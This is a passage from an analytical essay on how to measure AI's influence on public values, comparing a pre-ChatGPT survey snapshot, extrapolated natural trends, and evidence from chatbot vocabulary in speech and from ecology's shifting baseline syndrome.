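Getting a single number rather than a range requires a further assumption about how AI's effect grows with use. If the effect is proportional to use, the 40-point difference in use between the regions produced a 4-point difference in support, or 0.1 points of support for each point of use. AI would then have added 6 points in the high-use regions and 2 in the low-use ones, and support would have risen by 6 points in both without it. But if the first people to use chatbots have the most influence, for example because they are journalists or teachers, much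 of AI's effect could already be present at 20% use, and this calculation would underestimate the total. Martin and Yurukoglu needed a full model of viewers and voters to make this kind of extrapolation for one television channel with a known slant.

Staggered releases could help answer the narrower question of how one more assistant affects people who already have access to others. Companies have launched several assistants months later in the European Union than in the United States, and phone makers could put an assistant on the home screen of some models and not others. Researchers who surveyed people before and after could use these differences much as Martin and Yurukoglu used channel positions.

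## Should public values be fixed as they stood before ChatGPT?

If too few people today live without AI, researchers can look back to a time when more people did. The snapshot baseline uses a record of public values from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The record is good enough to help measure AI's influence, as long as nobody attributes every change since 2022 to AI. The case for using it to decide which values count is much weaker, and gets weaker as the record ages.

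### What the record contains

The obvious core of such a baseline is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. It asks about trust, democracy, immigration, gender equality and much else, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. Its seventh wave surveyed 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories from 2017 to 2022. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive, combines this wave with a sister survey in Europe, for a total of 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories.

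National polls would add detail, and the laws in force would show what each society had settled on, but laws can differ from what polls find. When a Supreme Court ruling legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States in 2015, a record of the law would have changed immediately in states that had not recognised it before, whatever people there thought.

The survey wave also didn't measure every country's values at the same time. Interviewers finished in the United States in May 2017, five and a half years before ChatGPT, but started in India in June 2023, six months after it. Researchers who want only answers from before ChatGPT have to leave out India, and if they use the American answers as a baseline, they will attribute five years of earlier change to AI.

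Even so, the record has advantages over the no-AI counterfactual. It exists, and anyone can download it and check calculations based on it. Later AI systems cannot change what people told an interviewer in 2018, and the record doesn't depend on people remembering what they used to think.

Archivists still correct the joint dataset, which is in its fifth version and comes with a list of errata. The European Values Study reports that the seventh wave closed only in April 2024, with the late data from India. Anyone using a snapshot would therefore have to specify a version and keep a copy. Someone would also have to turn the survey answers into guidance for an AI system, and would do so today, perhaps with AI's help.

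### AI before 2022, and the pandemic

The record isn't free of AI influence. Twitter had used machine learning in its feed for a year when the American interviews took place, and recommender systems were common elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Chaney and colleagues in which recommender systems learned from behaviour that their own recommendations had shaped, which made users more alike.

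A pre-ChatGPT baseline includes whatever feeds had done to opinion by 2022. This is a serious problem for a claim about AI as a whole, but a smaller one for a claim about chatbots, because subtracting the baseline removes the earlier effect of feeds, at least where it has lasted. Feeds kept changing after 2022, though, so later shifts in opinion still mix their effects with those of chatbots.

An analyst could choose an earlier date. The combined European and world survey data go back to 1981 and cover 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories. However, an earlier baseline adds years of change that had nothing to do with AI. A snapshot from 1990 would be almost free of influence from recommender systems, but it would be nearly useless for estimating what chatbots have done.

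The pandemic creates a similar trade-off. Suppose that trust in government was normally 50%, rose to 58% during the emergency and then returned to 50%. An analyst who used 58% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that AI had lowered trust by 8 points. The fieldwork dates listed by GESIS suggest that this problem affects only part of the seventh wave. In 50 of the 66 countries and territories, interviews began before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020. The other 16 include Iran, where they began that same month, and Canada, where they took place in October 2020. The dates don't show whether the pandemic changed anyone's answers. But analysts who exclude interviews from the pandemic have to rely on answers that were already at least two and a half years old when ChatGPT came out.

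### How steady are people's moral answers?

Asking someone once may also be a poor guide to what they think. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Their analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

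In one of these pairs, the first patient was obese, had no children, did not drink and had no convictions for violent crime. The second was of normal weight and had three dependent children, one drink a day and two such convictions. The patients were alike in every other respect that the researchers listed, such as their time on the waiting list.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were least consistent on the pairs they found hardest. Two single readings would disagree even more often than this. Someone who gives their less usual answer at random 20% of the time will give different answers in two sittings

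2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of the time.

A national percentage is steadier, because people who waver in opposite directions partly cancel out. If a share s of the public leans towards "yes" and everyone gives the opposite answer with probability p, a survey will find

s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = p + (1 − 2p)s.

With p at 10%, true support of 80% shows up as 74% and 70% shows up as 66%, so a real fall of 10 points looks like a fall of 8. The error is moderate, and this random wavering never turns a majority into a minority. The instability that Keswani and colleagues found is therefore a stronger objection to freezing one person's answers, as a personal assistant might, than to freezing a country's. The rates they found may not apply to ordinary survey questions, since most of the repeated pairs were deliberately difficult.

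Some of the changes may not have been noise. Many participants relied more and more on the one feature they considered most important. They might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they might have been working out what they really thought, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to know people's reasons. A survey archive has the same limitation because it mostly contains answers without reasons.

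Their results also show that a snapshot can go out of date within days. The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. They repeated this with four different training sessions, and for three of the four, the errors for the 153 least stable people increased over time.

### Questions that nobody had asked

A record of public values from before ChatGPT would contain little about AI itself. According to Lau and Nugroho in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, no standardised global data on what people thought about AI existed when Gallup set out to measure awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026. A developer therefore can't use a worldwide snapshot from 2022 to find out whether people want AI to diagnose illnesses or decide who gets a loan.

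Switzerland is a partial exception. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked both times about seven decisions that AI might make, including medical diagnosis, hiring and the release of prisoners. These are the averages across the seven:

| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
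|---|---|---|
| AI is not at all acceptable | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI is definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI may decide if a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI may decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

All of these changes except the last were statistically significant. They also went in the opposite direction from Großmann's example, in which a society becomes more willing to let AI act for itself as more people encounter it. The public had become warier by the second survey, even though 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

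The survey does not show why. News coverage of AI grew enormously over these months, and Baumann and colleagues suggest that stories about errors and bias in language models probably played a part. They also point out that people's idea of AI may have changed. Both questionnaires explained the term with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, but respondents in 2023 may still have been thinking of ChatGPT. If so, the two questionnaires used the same wording but measured opinions about different things.

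A developer who used the 2022 answers as a fixed baseline would have more permission to automate decisions than the public was willing to give 17 months later. It is hard to see why the earlier answers should take priority, since most people who gave them had little experience of the technology. Their answers were free of ChatGPT's influence partly because they knew nothing about it, and this problem is hard to avoid in any snapshot of opinion about AI that excludes ChatGPT's influence.

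### What an earlier snapshot would have fixed

The most familiar objection is that values sometimes improve. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that only 27% of US adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal in 1996. By 2022, support had reached 71%. An AI system aligned to the public of 1996 would by then have been following a view that most people had given up. The initial-reward objective has the same problem, because it keeps serving someone's first preferences after those preferences have changed for good reasons.

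Defenders of the 2022 date might reply that it is a better place to stop because values had improved by then. That argument relies on a judgment about which values are right, which the date only happens to match, and people in 1996 could have made the same argument for their own time.

Later polls show how the snapshot can mislead when used to measure AI's influence. Support for same-sex marriage was still 71% in 2023 but had fallen to 65% by May 2026. Comparing only the snapshot with the present would attribute the whole 6-point drop to AI. Yet most of the drop came from Republicans, only 37% of whom now support same-sex marriage, while the views of Democrats and independents changed little. Party politics therefore seems the first explanation to check, although this doesn't rule out AI.

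The change is also close to the limit of what such polls can detect. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for its sample of 1,001 adults. If the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points,

so a 6-point fall only just exceeds it. A second question makes a real decline more likely. The share who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026.

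### How a fixed target can hold values in place

A developer who aligns AI systems with old values might also stop people from leaving those values behind. Tomašev and colleagues model this form of lock-in with a simulated population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a list of numbers, V, and the assistant's model of those values is another list, M. At each step, the person's values change as follows:

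V(t+1) = V(t) + exploration + s(N − V) + α(M − V) + w(E − V).

Exploration is small random change. N is the average of the values of the person's neighbours, and s is how strongly the neighbours influence the person. E is the set of values that works best in present conditions, and w is how quickly people learn it from experience. α, which Tomašev and colleagues call the alignment strength, is how strongly the assistant pulls people towards its picture of them. This is closer to influence than to the usual meaning of alignment.

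The assistant meanwhile updates its picture:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

The learning rate, λ, is how quickly it does so. With a low λ, the assistant pulls its user towards who they were some time ago.

Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed v. Ignoring random exploration and neighbours, people end up behind E by

(1 + α/λ) · v/w.

Without an assistant, the lag would be v/w. With the paper's default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the lag is 11 times as long as without one.

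The simulations gave similar results for sudden changes. Recovery took longer with stronger alignment, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme shock, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted. People in the second population kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Much of the delay disappeared when the assistants learned faster.

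A personal assistant with a low λ does eventually catch up with its user, whereas a public snapshot never moves. The closest match in the paper is an extension in which developers also pull every assistant towards one fixed set of values, C. If the strength of that pull is c, the effect on people is the same as a direct pull towards C of strength

k = αc/(λ + c).

In stable conditions, and again leaving out neighbours, people settle at

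(wE + kC)/(w + k).

With α, λ and c all at 0.1 and w at the default of 0.05, k is also 0.05, and people settle halfway between the old values and the ones that suit their conditions. If conditions keep moving away from C, the gap keeps growing, because people adjust to only half of each change.

Institutions can make the delay worse. In another extension, E itself moves partly towards the population's current values, as when legislators follow public opinion. People whose values lag then slow their institutions, which leaves those people with less to catch up with. An analyst who compared opinion with the law might find that they closely agree and miss that AI had slowed both.

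These results depend heavily on E. In the model, E is the best-adapted set of values, and people score higher the closer they are to it, so an assistant that pulls them towards the past is almost bound to do harm when conditions change. But conditions can also reward worse values. Under a government that punishes dissent, the values that bring people the most success might include obedience and silence. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish harmful change from adaptation, and that anchoring people to earlier values could protect them, for example when human rights protections are eroding. The model shows that a fixed target slows movement towards E, whether or not E is an improvement.

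Its size in real life is also unknown. Tomašev and colleagues chose α and λ for the simulation and did not estimate them from data. Their simulated population has no births or deaths, so it leaves out change caused by younger people replacing older ones.

### Evidence, an alarm or an expiry date

The lock-in result applies to a snapshot of public values that AI systems actively serve. The objection mostly doesn't apply to an archive that researchers only consult to measure change, because consulting it doesn't pull values toward the old ones. New surveys are already producing figures to compare with the earlier data. The World Values Survey planned its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026. Fieldwork for the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* began in December 2025, with many of its long-running questions unchanged.

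Repeated interviews with the same people would be more informative than two separate samples. Boukes's *World Value Survey* describes the Dutch part of the project, which includes a panel for comparing people's answers in 2012, 2020 and 2026. The panel can show whether individuals changed their minds or the makeup of the population changed. The 2012 and 2020 answers also show how much these people's values changed before ChatGPT. If they changed as much between 2012 and 2020 as they did afterwards, a large gap between 2020 and 2026 would be weak evidence of AI's influence.

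A snapshot could also serve as an alarm. A regulator might agree in advance to investigate whenever opinion on a question moves further from the 2022 record than chance would easily explain. The World Values Survey required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, so the difference between two such surveys has a margin of error of about 4 points. With the threshold set there, about 5% of unchanged questions would cross it by chance, so a regulator who tracked 200 questions should expect around ten false alarms per country. The alarm would also miss any case in which AI had kept opinion from moving. But it only has to start an inquiry. The fall in support for same-sex marriage would have set it off, and investigators would soon have found that the change was mostly among Republicans.

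If a developer uses the snapshot as a target, an expiry date would limit the damage. For example, the 2022 record could apply until the end of 2027, and the developer would need a separate public decision to adopt newer opinions before then. This would stop a company from treating a sudden shift, perhaps one that its own products had caused, as a new mandate. It would also give researchers time to find out why people had changed their minds. When the record expires, however, the developer has to consult a public that has lived with AI for five years and whose opinions AI may have influenced, which is the problem the snapshot was meant to avoid.

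How long a baseline should last probably depends on the question. Swiss views on automated decisions changed within 17 months as people learned what AI could do, so holding people to their first impressions for five years would be hard to defend. There is a better case for keeping a legal protection for a minority until a legislature or court openly decides to change it, because people may rely on it for decades.

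## Is there a natural drift of values that AI has not influenced?

A record of values from 2022 goes out of date partly because values would have kept changing without AI. The natural-drift baseline allows for this by extending earlier trends to the present. It can work reasonably well for the first year or two after a technology arrives, but the result depends heavily on the shape the analyst assumes for the trend. The baseline also gives little guidance on which values should count, because a change is not better just for being natural.

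### Three meanings of "natural"

People may call a change in values natural because it arose by chance as people copied one another, because nobody steered it, or because it would have happened without AI. A change can be natural in one of these ways and not in another. A government campaign against smoking steers opinion, but it would have gone ahead without AI. Early versions of ChatGPT overused the word "delve", and people then began to say it more often. That change would not have happened without AI, but apparently nobody at OpenAI planned it.

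In *On Nature* (1874), John Stuart Mill complained about how heavily people rely on the word "natural". He distinguished two main senses: everything that happens, and only what happens without deliberate human action. In the broad sense, AI's influence is as natural as anything else. In the narrow sense, laws, schools and protest movements are unnatural too, and a baseline that excluded them would describe no society that has ever existed.

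For measuring AI's influence, the only suitable meaning of "natural" drift is drift that would have happened without AI. It resembles the natural reward evolution in the formal models, except that an analyst has to estimate it from old surveys rather than specify it in a simulation.

### Telling chance from preference

Researchers who study cultural evolution use "drift" for change that comes from chance alone. Suppose that 100 people speak a language, and half of them say "sneaked" and half "snuck". Each of the next 100 speakers copies someone at random. On average the split stays at 50%, but the standard deviation is

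√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

Each generation copies what the previous one ended up with, so the changes accumulate. One form can eventually replace the other even if nobody prefers it.

Selection is a bias in the copying, for whatever reason. In the version of this model that Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, use, it multiplies the odds of a form (the share who use it divided by the share who don't) by a constant in each generation:

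expected odds next = eˢ × odds now.

If s is zero, there is only drift. If s stays positive, the form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt it, which gives an S-curve.

Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, an early version of a paper published in *Nature* in 2017, tested for selection in 36 English verbs with two competing past tenses. They had about 704,000 examples from American texts written between 1810 and 2009. Their test divides each change in a form's share, from v₁ at time t₁ to v₂ at time t₂, by a measure of how large a change chance tends to produce:

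(v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁)).

Under drift alone, the results should average about zero, and they differed significantly from zero for only six verbs. Writers were moving towards "dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck", against the usual expectation that irregular verbs become regular, and towards "weaved" and "smelled". For the other 30, the test couldn't rule out chance, but that doesn't show that chance was responsible.

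Whether a verb's change looks like drift or selection can depend on how researchers group the years. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, reran the test with 13 groupings. With most groupings, the test found selection in three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. In the original grouping, whose first period covers several decades, "burned" started with an 86% share, and the change looked compatible with drift. Grouped by decade, its share rose from 36% to 62% to 82%, which looks much more like selection. With a newer method, Guerrero Montero and colleagues put "burn" among the ten verbs most likely to be under selection, though drift remained hard to exclude for most of the 36.

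These researchers had two centuries of text, but the World Values Survey has completed only seven waves, so there is little prospect of showing whether a given change in values was random. Detecting selection would not identify its cause either. Guerrero Montero and colleagues' method could estimate from word frequencies when Spanish spelling reforms took effect, but its measure of selection, s, combines every influence on people's choices. A similar method might show that something began influencing a value in 2023 without showing that it was AI.

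### Extending a trend

If values changed by pure drift, meaning by chance, the next change is as likely to be down as up, and the best forecast is the latest figure rather than an extension of the past trend. Anyone who extends a trend assumes that something other than chance was driving it and would have continued.

The method has worked well for vocabulary. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues borrowed it from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic. For each word in millions of biomedical abstracts, they projected its 2024 frequency by extending a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies, then compared the projection with the actual figure. "Delves" was 28 times as common as projected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected.

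Kobak and colleagues also made the same kind of projection for earlier years to measure its usual error. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than 1 point, so 4.5 points is unusual. During the pandemic, however, some words exceeded theirs by up to 3.7 points. Any large disturbance can cause such a gap, whether or not AI is involved. Kobak and colleagues could distinguish the pandemic's effect from ChatGPT's because the pandemic brought in words like "lockdown", while ChatGPT brought in stylistic words. Percentages in an opinion poll don't give researchers a similar way to identify the cause of a change.

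Projections also become less reliable the further they extend. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) fitted lines to data from 2018–2022 and extended them to the end of 2025. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. They attribute the difference to AI editing, but warn that the line becomes less trustworthy over time because people may pick up AI's style themselves or start avoiding words associated with it.

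For values, the shape of the trend is a bigger problem. In an invented example, surveys of 1,000 people find support for a policy at 10% in 2014, 18% in 2018 and 31% in 2022, all before ChatGPT's release, and then at 44% in 2026. The straight line that best fits the first three surveys rises by 10.5 points every four years and reaches 41% in 2026. An S-curve in which the odds of support double every four years, from 1/9 to 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9, reaches 47%.

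| Assumption about earlier change | Projected support in 2026 | Implied AI influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance | 31% | +13 points |
| Straight line | 41% | +3 points |
| S-curve | 47% | −3 points |

The line comes within 2 points of all three surveys, and the S-curve comes within half a point. Both gaps are within the surveys' margin of error, so we cannot tell from the data which is right, even though one implies that AI raised support and the other that AI lowered it.

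Sometimes we can rule out a trend line because it projects an impossible figure. A straight line through the three figures for "burned" would put its share in the next decade at 106%, while an S-curve gives about 93%. But a line and an S-curve can also give similar projections that are both wrong. From Gallup's figures for support for same-sex marriage in 1996 and 2022 (27% and 71%), a line projects 78% for 2026 and an S-curve 77%. The actual figure is 65%. With either projection as the baseline, we would attribute a fall of 12 or 13 points to AI, about twice the 6-point fall from the 2022 snapshot, even though party politics is the more likely cause.

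An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing the shape before seeing the current figure, testing it on earlier periods as Kobak and colleagues did, and reporting the range across several plausible shapes. In the invented example, that range would run from −3 to +13 points, which is unsatisfying but more accurate than any one of the three figures alone.

### When AI speeds up an existing trend

A further difficulty, even with a correct trend, is that AI may favour things that were already spreading. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, searched unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text, for words that AI favours. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers from before and after 2022 for each podcast. The episodes contain about 22 million words.

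Of the 20 AI-associated words that occurred, 14 became more common and 6 less common. Their weighted average increase was statistically significant, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change overall. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. But "realm" and "crucial", which chatbots also overuse, became significantly rarer.

The size of the shift depends a good deal on how one counts. The biggest increases were in rare words, so the combined frequency of the 20 words rose only about 4%, from 214 to 223 uses per million. Much of that came from "align", which Anderson and colleagues suspect rose because people were talking about AI alignment. Without it, the rise is just over 1%.

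Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open, noting that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and that language models may have picked up the trend and amplified it. The comparison with synonyms does not rule this out, because if models learn to favour words that are already on the rise, those words will increase faster than their synonyms even if AI has no effect on how anyone speaks.

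The same could happen with values. An assistant trained on recent writing, and on ratings from a particular group of people, may lean towards views that are already becoming more popular. Suppose those views would have gained 5 points without AI and actually gained 7, while other views stayed level. Comparing the two groups of views gives an AI effect of 7 points, but the true effect is 2. If AI only made the change happen sooner, its effect will later shrink, because support would eventually have reached the same level without it. The estimate would then depend on the year of the survey.

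A larger study gives stronger evidence that AI was a cause of the change in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. They compared each word with a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, instead of extrapolating from the word's own past use. They chose the mix because its use had followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release, so the baseline includes any trend the word already had.

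In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its baseline 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar rise of 47%, but their sample of speech was too small for it to be statistically significant. Yakura and colleagues also tested 28 earlier months as the starting date and found no comparable acceleration in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often. A trend could still have steepened by coincidence in late 2022, but it is hard to see why so many of these words would have accelerated together.

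They then ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Chatbots can therefore change how people talk, at least for a few minutes. Word choice is very different from values, but researchers could use the same method to study values, with survey questions in place of words. They would need questions on which AI had not already influenced people's answers, which would be harder to find than neutral words.

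After the press and social media made "delve" known as a sign of AI writing, its use in the same podcasts fell to 15% below its baseline. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers were avoiding the word, and newer models had also stopped favouring it. Its use must have crossed the baseline as it fell. Anyone who measured AI's influence at that moment would have found none, although AI had first raised the word's use and was probably now helping to lower it.

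### Does natural change deserve deference?

Even a perfect estimate of the no-AI trend would not show why AI systems or legislators should follow it. Mill thought that appeals to nature had produced false morality and bad law. He observed that nature does, every day, nearly everything for which people are hanged or imprisoned. If "natural" means without deliberate human action, a prejudice that parents pass on without thinking counts as natural, but the campaign to abolish slavery does not.

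Cass Sunstein's article "Lochner's Legacy" (1987) describes a legal version of this mistake. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein argued that the justices of that period went wrong by treating the market as part of nature, though judge-made law had shaped it. They saw any redistributive law as a departure from neutrality, even though the existing distribution was also a product of law. Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003) disputes this account of what the justices believed, but the point about baselines holds even if he is right about the history. A pre-2022 trend in values is the product of school curricula, media ownership and the ranking rules of social networks, all of which somebody chose. A regulator who treats a return to that trend as neutral, and any departure from it as interference, is endorsing those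 choices.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that norms that work badly no longer tend to die out, which would remove one reason to trust natural changes in values. On Hanson's account, there used to be many small cultures, and war, famine and disease eliminated those with harmful norms. Now there are a few very large cultures, wealth and peace shield them from their mistakes, and norms change faster than selection can correct them. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. A norm can help a culture survive and spread without being good, as norms of conquest once did, so the argument is limited as a guide to what people should value. It still gives a reason to doubt that culture left to itself will correct its errors. It is also a reason to worry about AI, because if millions of people consult the same few models, there may be even less variety for selection to work on.

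*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) goes further back, to the biological origin of values. It starts with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave them a pill to cause this belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments treat moral values similarly. They claim that people are not justified in holding these values because natural selection shaped them, and it favours reproduction rather than moral truth. Some versions target all values, while others target only a few, such as egoism or the wish for retribution.

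These arguments are very controversial, and Dale and Saad don't claim that they succeed. But the arguments make it hard to defend the no-AI trend by pointing to where its values came from. Learning that a value came from a chatbot may undercut someone's reason for holding it without showing that the value is wrong, and learning that it came from evolution or an unexamined tradition does much the same. Anyone who prefers the older source has to show that it was better at catching mistakes, which its age does not establish.

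The best case for unsteered change is that when values come from parents, friends, rival churches, novels and newspapers that disagree, no single source can steer the result, and one source may challenge another's errors. Dissenters can find others who agree with them and sometimes persuade the rest, as supporters of same-sex marriage did after 1996. AI could weaken these protections even if nobody meant it to. Yakura and colleagues describe AI as a hub, with a few systems talking to very many people. In their simulation of a social network, a hub that always favoured one word spread it much further than an ordinary speaker who favoured it just as consistently, including to people who had no contact with the hub.

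This is a good reason to worry about concentrated influence, but it supports using the no-AI trend as a baseline only where that trend had many sources. Brazil in the decades of Rede Globo's soap operas is a doubtful case, and a country with a single state broadcaster would not meet this condition even without AI. A country whose people used many assistants, with different makers and leanings, might come closer to meeting it.

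## Would people notice if the baseline itself moved?

Rival sources can correct a bad change in values only if somebody notices the change. Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for the way people overlook slow change in nature. Each generation takes the conditions it grew up with as normal, so a long decline looks small to everyone who lives through only part of it. There is fairly good evidence that younger people underestimate environmental decline. Something similar could happen with values, and old surveys would help people notice it, though they would not show that the earlier values were better.

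### One career at a time

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named "shifting baselines syndrome" in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that fisheries scientists treat the stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and judge later changes against it. Their successors then start from stocks that are already depleted. In an article for The Solutions Journal, Pauly later wrote more broadly that each generation takes its baseline from "the world and society around it". That baseline would include the society's values.

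Suppose that a stock falls by 30% during each career. Every scientist sees a decline of 30%, but after four careers the stock is

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

of its original size. It has fallen by 76%, and nobody has seen more than 30% of decline. This is much like the stepwise baseline in the formal models, with steps as long as a career, because each new comparison leaves out all the earlier losses.

### Two kinds of forgetting

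Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguished generational amnesia, in which younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time, from personal amnesia, in which people forget changes they lived through. They argued that researchers should not assume shifting baseline syndrome is occurring until they have shown that conditions changed and that people's perceptions fit the data.

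Suppose a village had 100 sparrows in 1990 and has 40 now. If residents in their sixties think there used to be about 100 and residents in their twenties think there used to be about 50, the village has generational amnesia. A resident in her sixties who knows there are about 40 now, and thinks there always were, has personal amnesia. Without the 1990 count, though, researchers could not rule out that there were never more than 40 sparrows and older residents wrongly remember more. This is called memory illusion, and it would produce the same gap between older and younger residents' estimates.

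Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked members of the public about long-term changes in ten British bird species. They found generational amnesia, and a few participants also showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). These few had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation. Older people may have other reasons to support conservation, so this is only suggestive evidence that forgetting weakens support.

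### Three generations of fishers

The best-known field study is by Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), who surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. They asked which species and fishing sites had once been plentiful but were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

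These numbers alone do not establish amnesia. Someone who has fished for 50 years has had more time to see species disappear and more chances at a record catch, so older fishers would report more losses even if everyone's memory were perfect. Fishers may also exaggerate their best catch, though probably not 25-fold. Stronger evidence is that few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had ever been productive, even though many people who remembered this were still alive. As far as the researchers could tell, the young had not lived through a period of slower loss either.

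*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers there also perceived a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did. People's baselines can reach back a little further than their careers. In *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, McClenachan and Neal (2023) report that lobster fishers in the Gulf of Maine thought the ecosystem had been natural about a decade, on average, before they started fishing.

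### How common is it?

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceive environmental change. Thirteen measures were unclear or conflicting. In 55 of the other 64 (86%), older people perceived more change or held higher baselines, consistent with the syndrome.

The review counted only the direction of each difference, not its size or statistical significance. It tested the 86% against the 50% expected if age made no difference. But if older people tend to remember the past as better than it was, we would expect more than 50% even without the syndrome. Soga and Gaston reply that nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was getting worse. So older people are probably right about the direction of change, but they could still be wrong about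 its size. Also, about 80% of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, and fisheries researchers may not have published studies that found no effect of age.

Each of the 73 studies compared age groups at a single date rather than following people over time, so the review cannot show that any population's baseline has fallen.

Some direct evidence also counts against shifting baseline syndrome. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found that more and less experienced managers of British nature reserves did not differ significantly in their estimates of current and maximum past bird numbers, or in how many birds they thought there should be. Any difference a larger sample might have revealed would have been too small to matter much in practice. The managers may have differed so little because they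 can consult bird counts instead of relying on memory. If so, the syndrome is less a fixed feature of human psychology than a result of lacking records or not using them.

### Causes and remedies

Soga and Gaston's *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), an earlier review, identifies a lack of records as the main cause of the syndrome. Most schemes for monitoring biodiversity in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human impacts were already more than half their current size. The other two causes are that people spend less time in nature and know less about plants and animals. People who don't notice a decline tolerate more of it, expect less and set lower targets. The environment can then get worse, and the next generation takes that worse state as its baseline. This feedback is plausible, but Soga and Gaston knew of no study that had measured the syndrome's effect on conservation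 policy.

They propose four remedies:

- restore natural environments, so that people can see what a richer one looks like
- collect data now and reconstruct past conditions from older evidence
- give people more direct contact with nature
- teach them about wildlife and how it has changed

Restoration is probably the most vivid of these. Wellington's 225-hectare Zealandia sanctuary, for example, is meant to return as closely as possible to its state before humans arrived. Information is easier to provide, but Soga and Gaston warn in their later review that its effects are often limited and short-lived. An archive of old surveys may therefore do little to change what the public considers normal, even if it is very useful to researchers.

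### Ecologists' own dispute over baselines

Even with better records, conservationists would still have to choose which baseline to use. In *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) distinguish between a known state at a fixed point in history and what would have happened without the intervention. Maron, Brownlie and colleagues found in *The many meanings of no net loss in environmental policy* that many governments and organisations have promised "no net loss" of biodiversity without making clear which baseline they mean.

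A recent starting point can hide most of a decline. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, set restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. It used data from the previous ten years and so ignored two centuries of loss, according to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions to Scotland* (2025). An AI company would have a similar problem if it had no records of users' values from before they started using its products.

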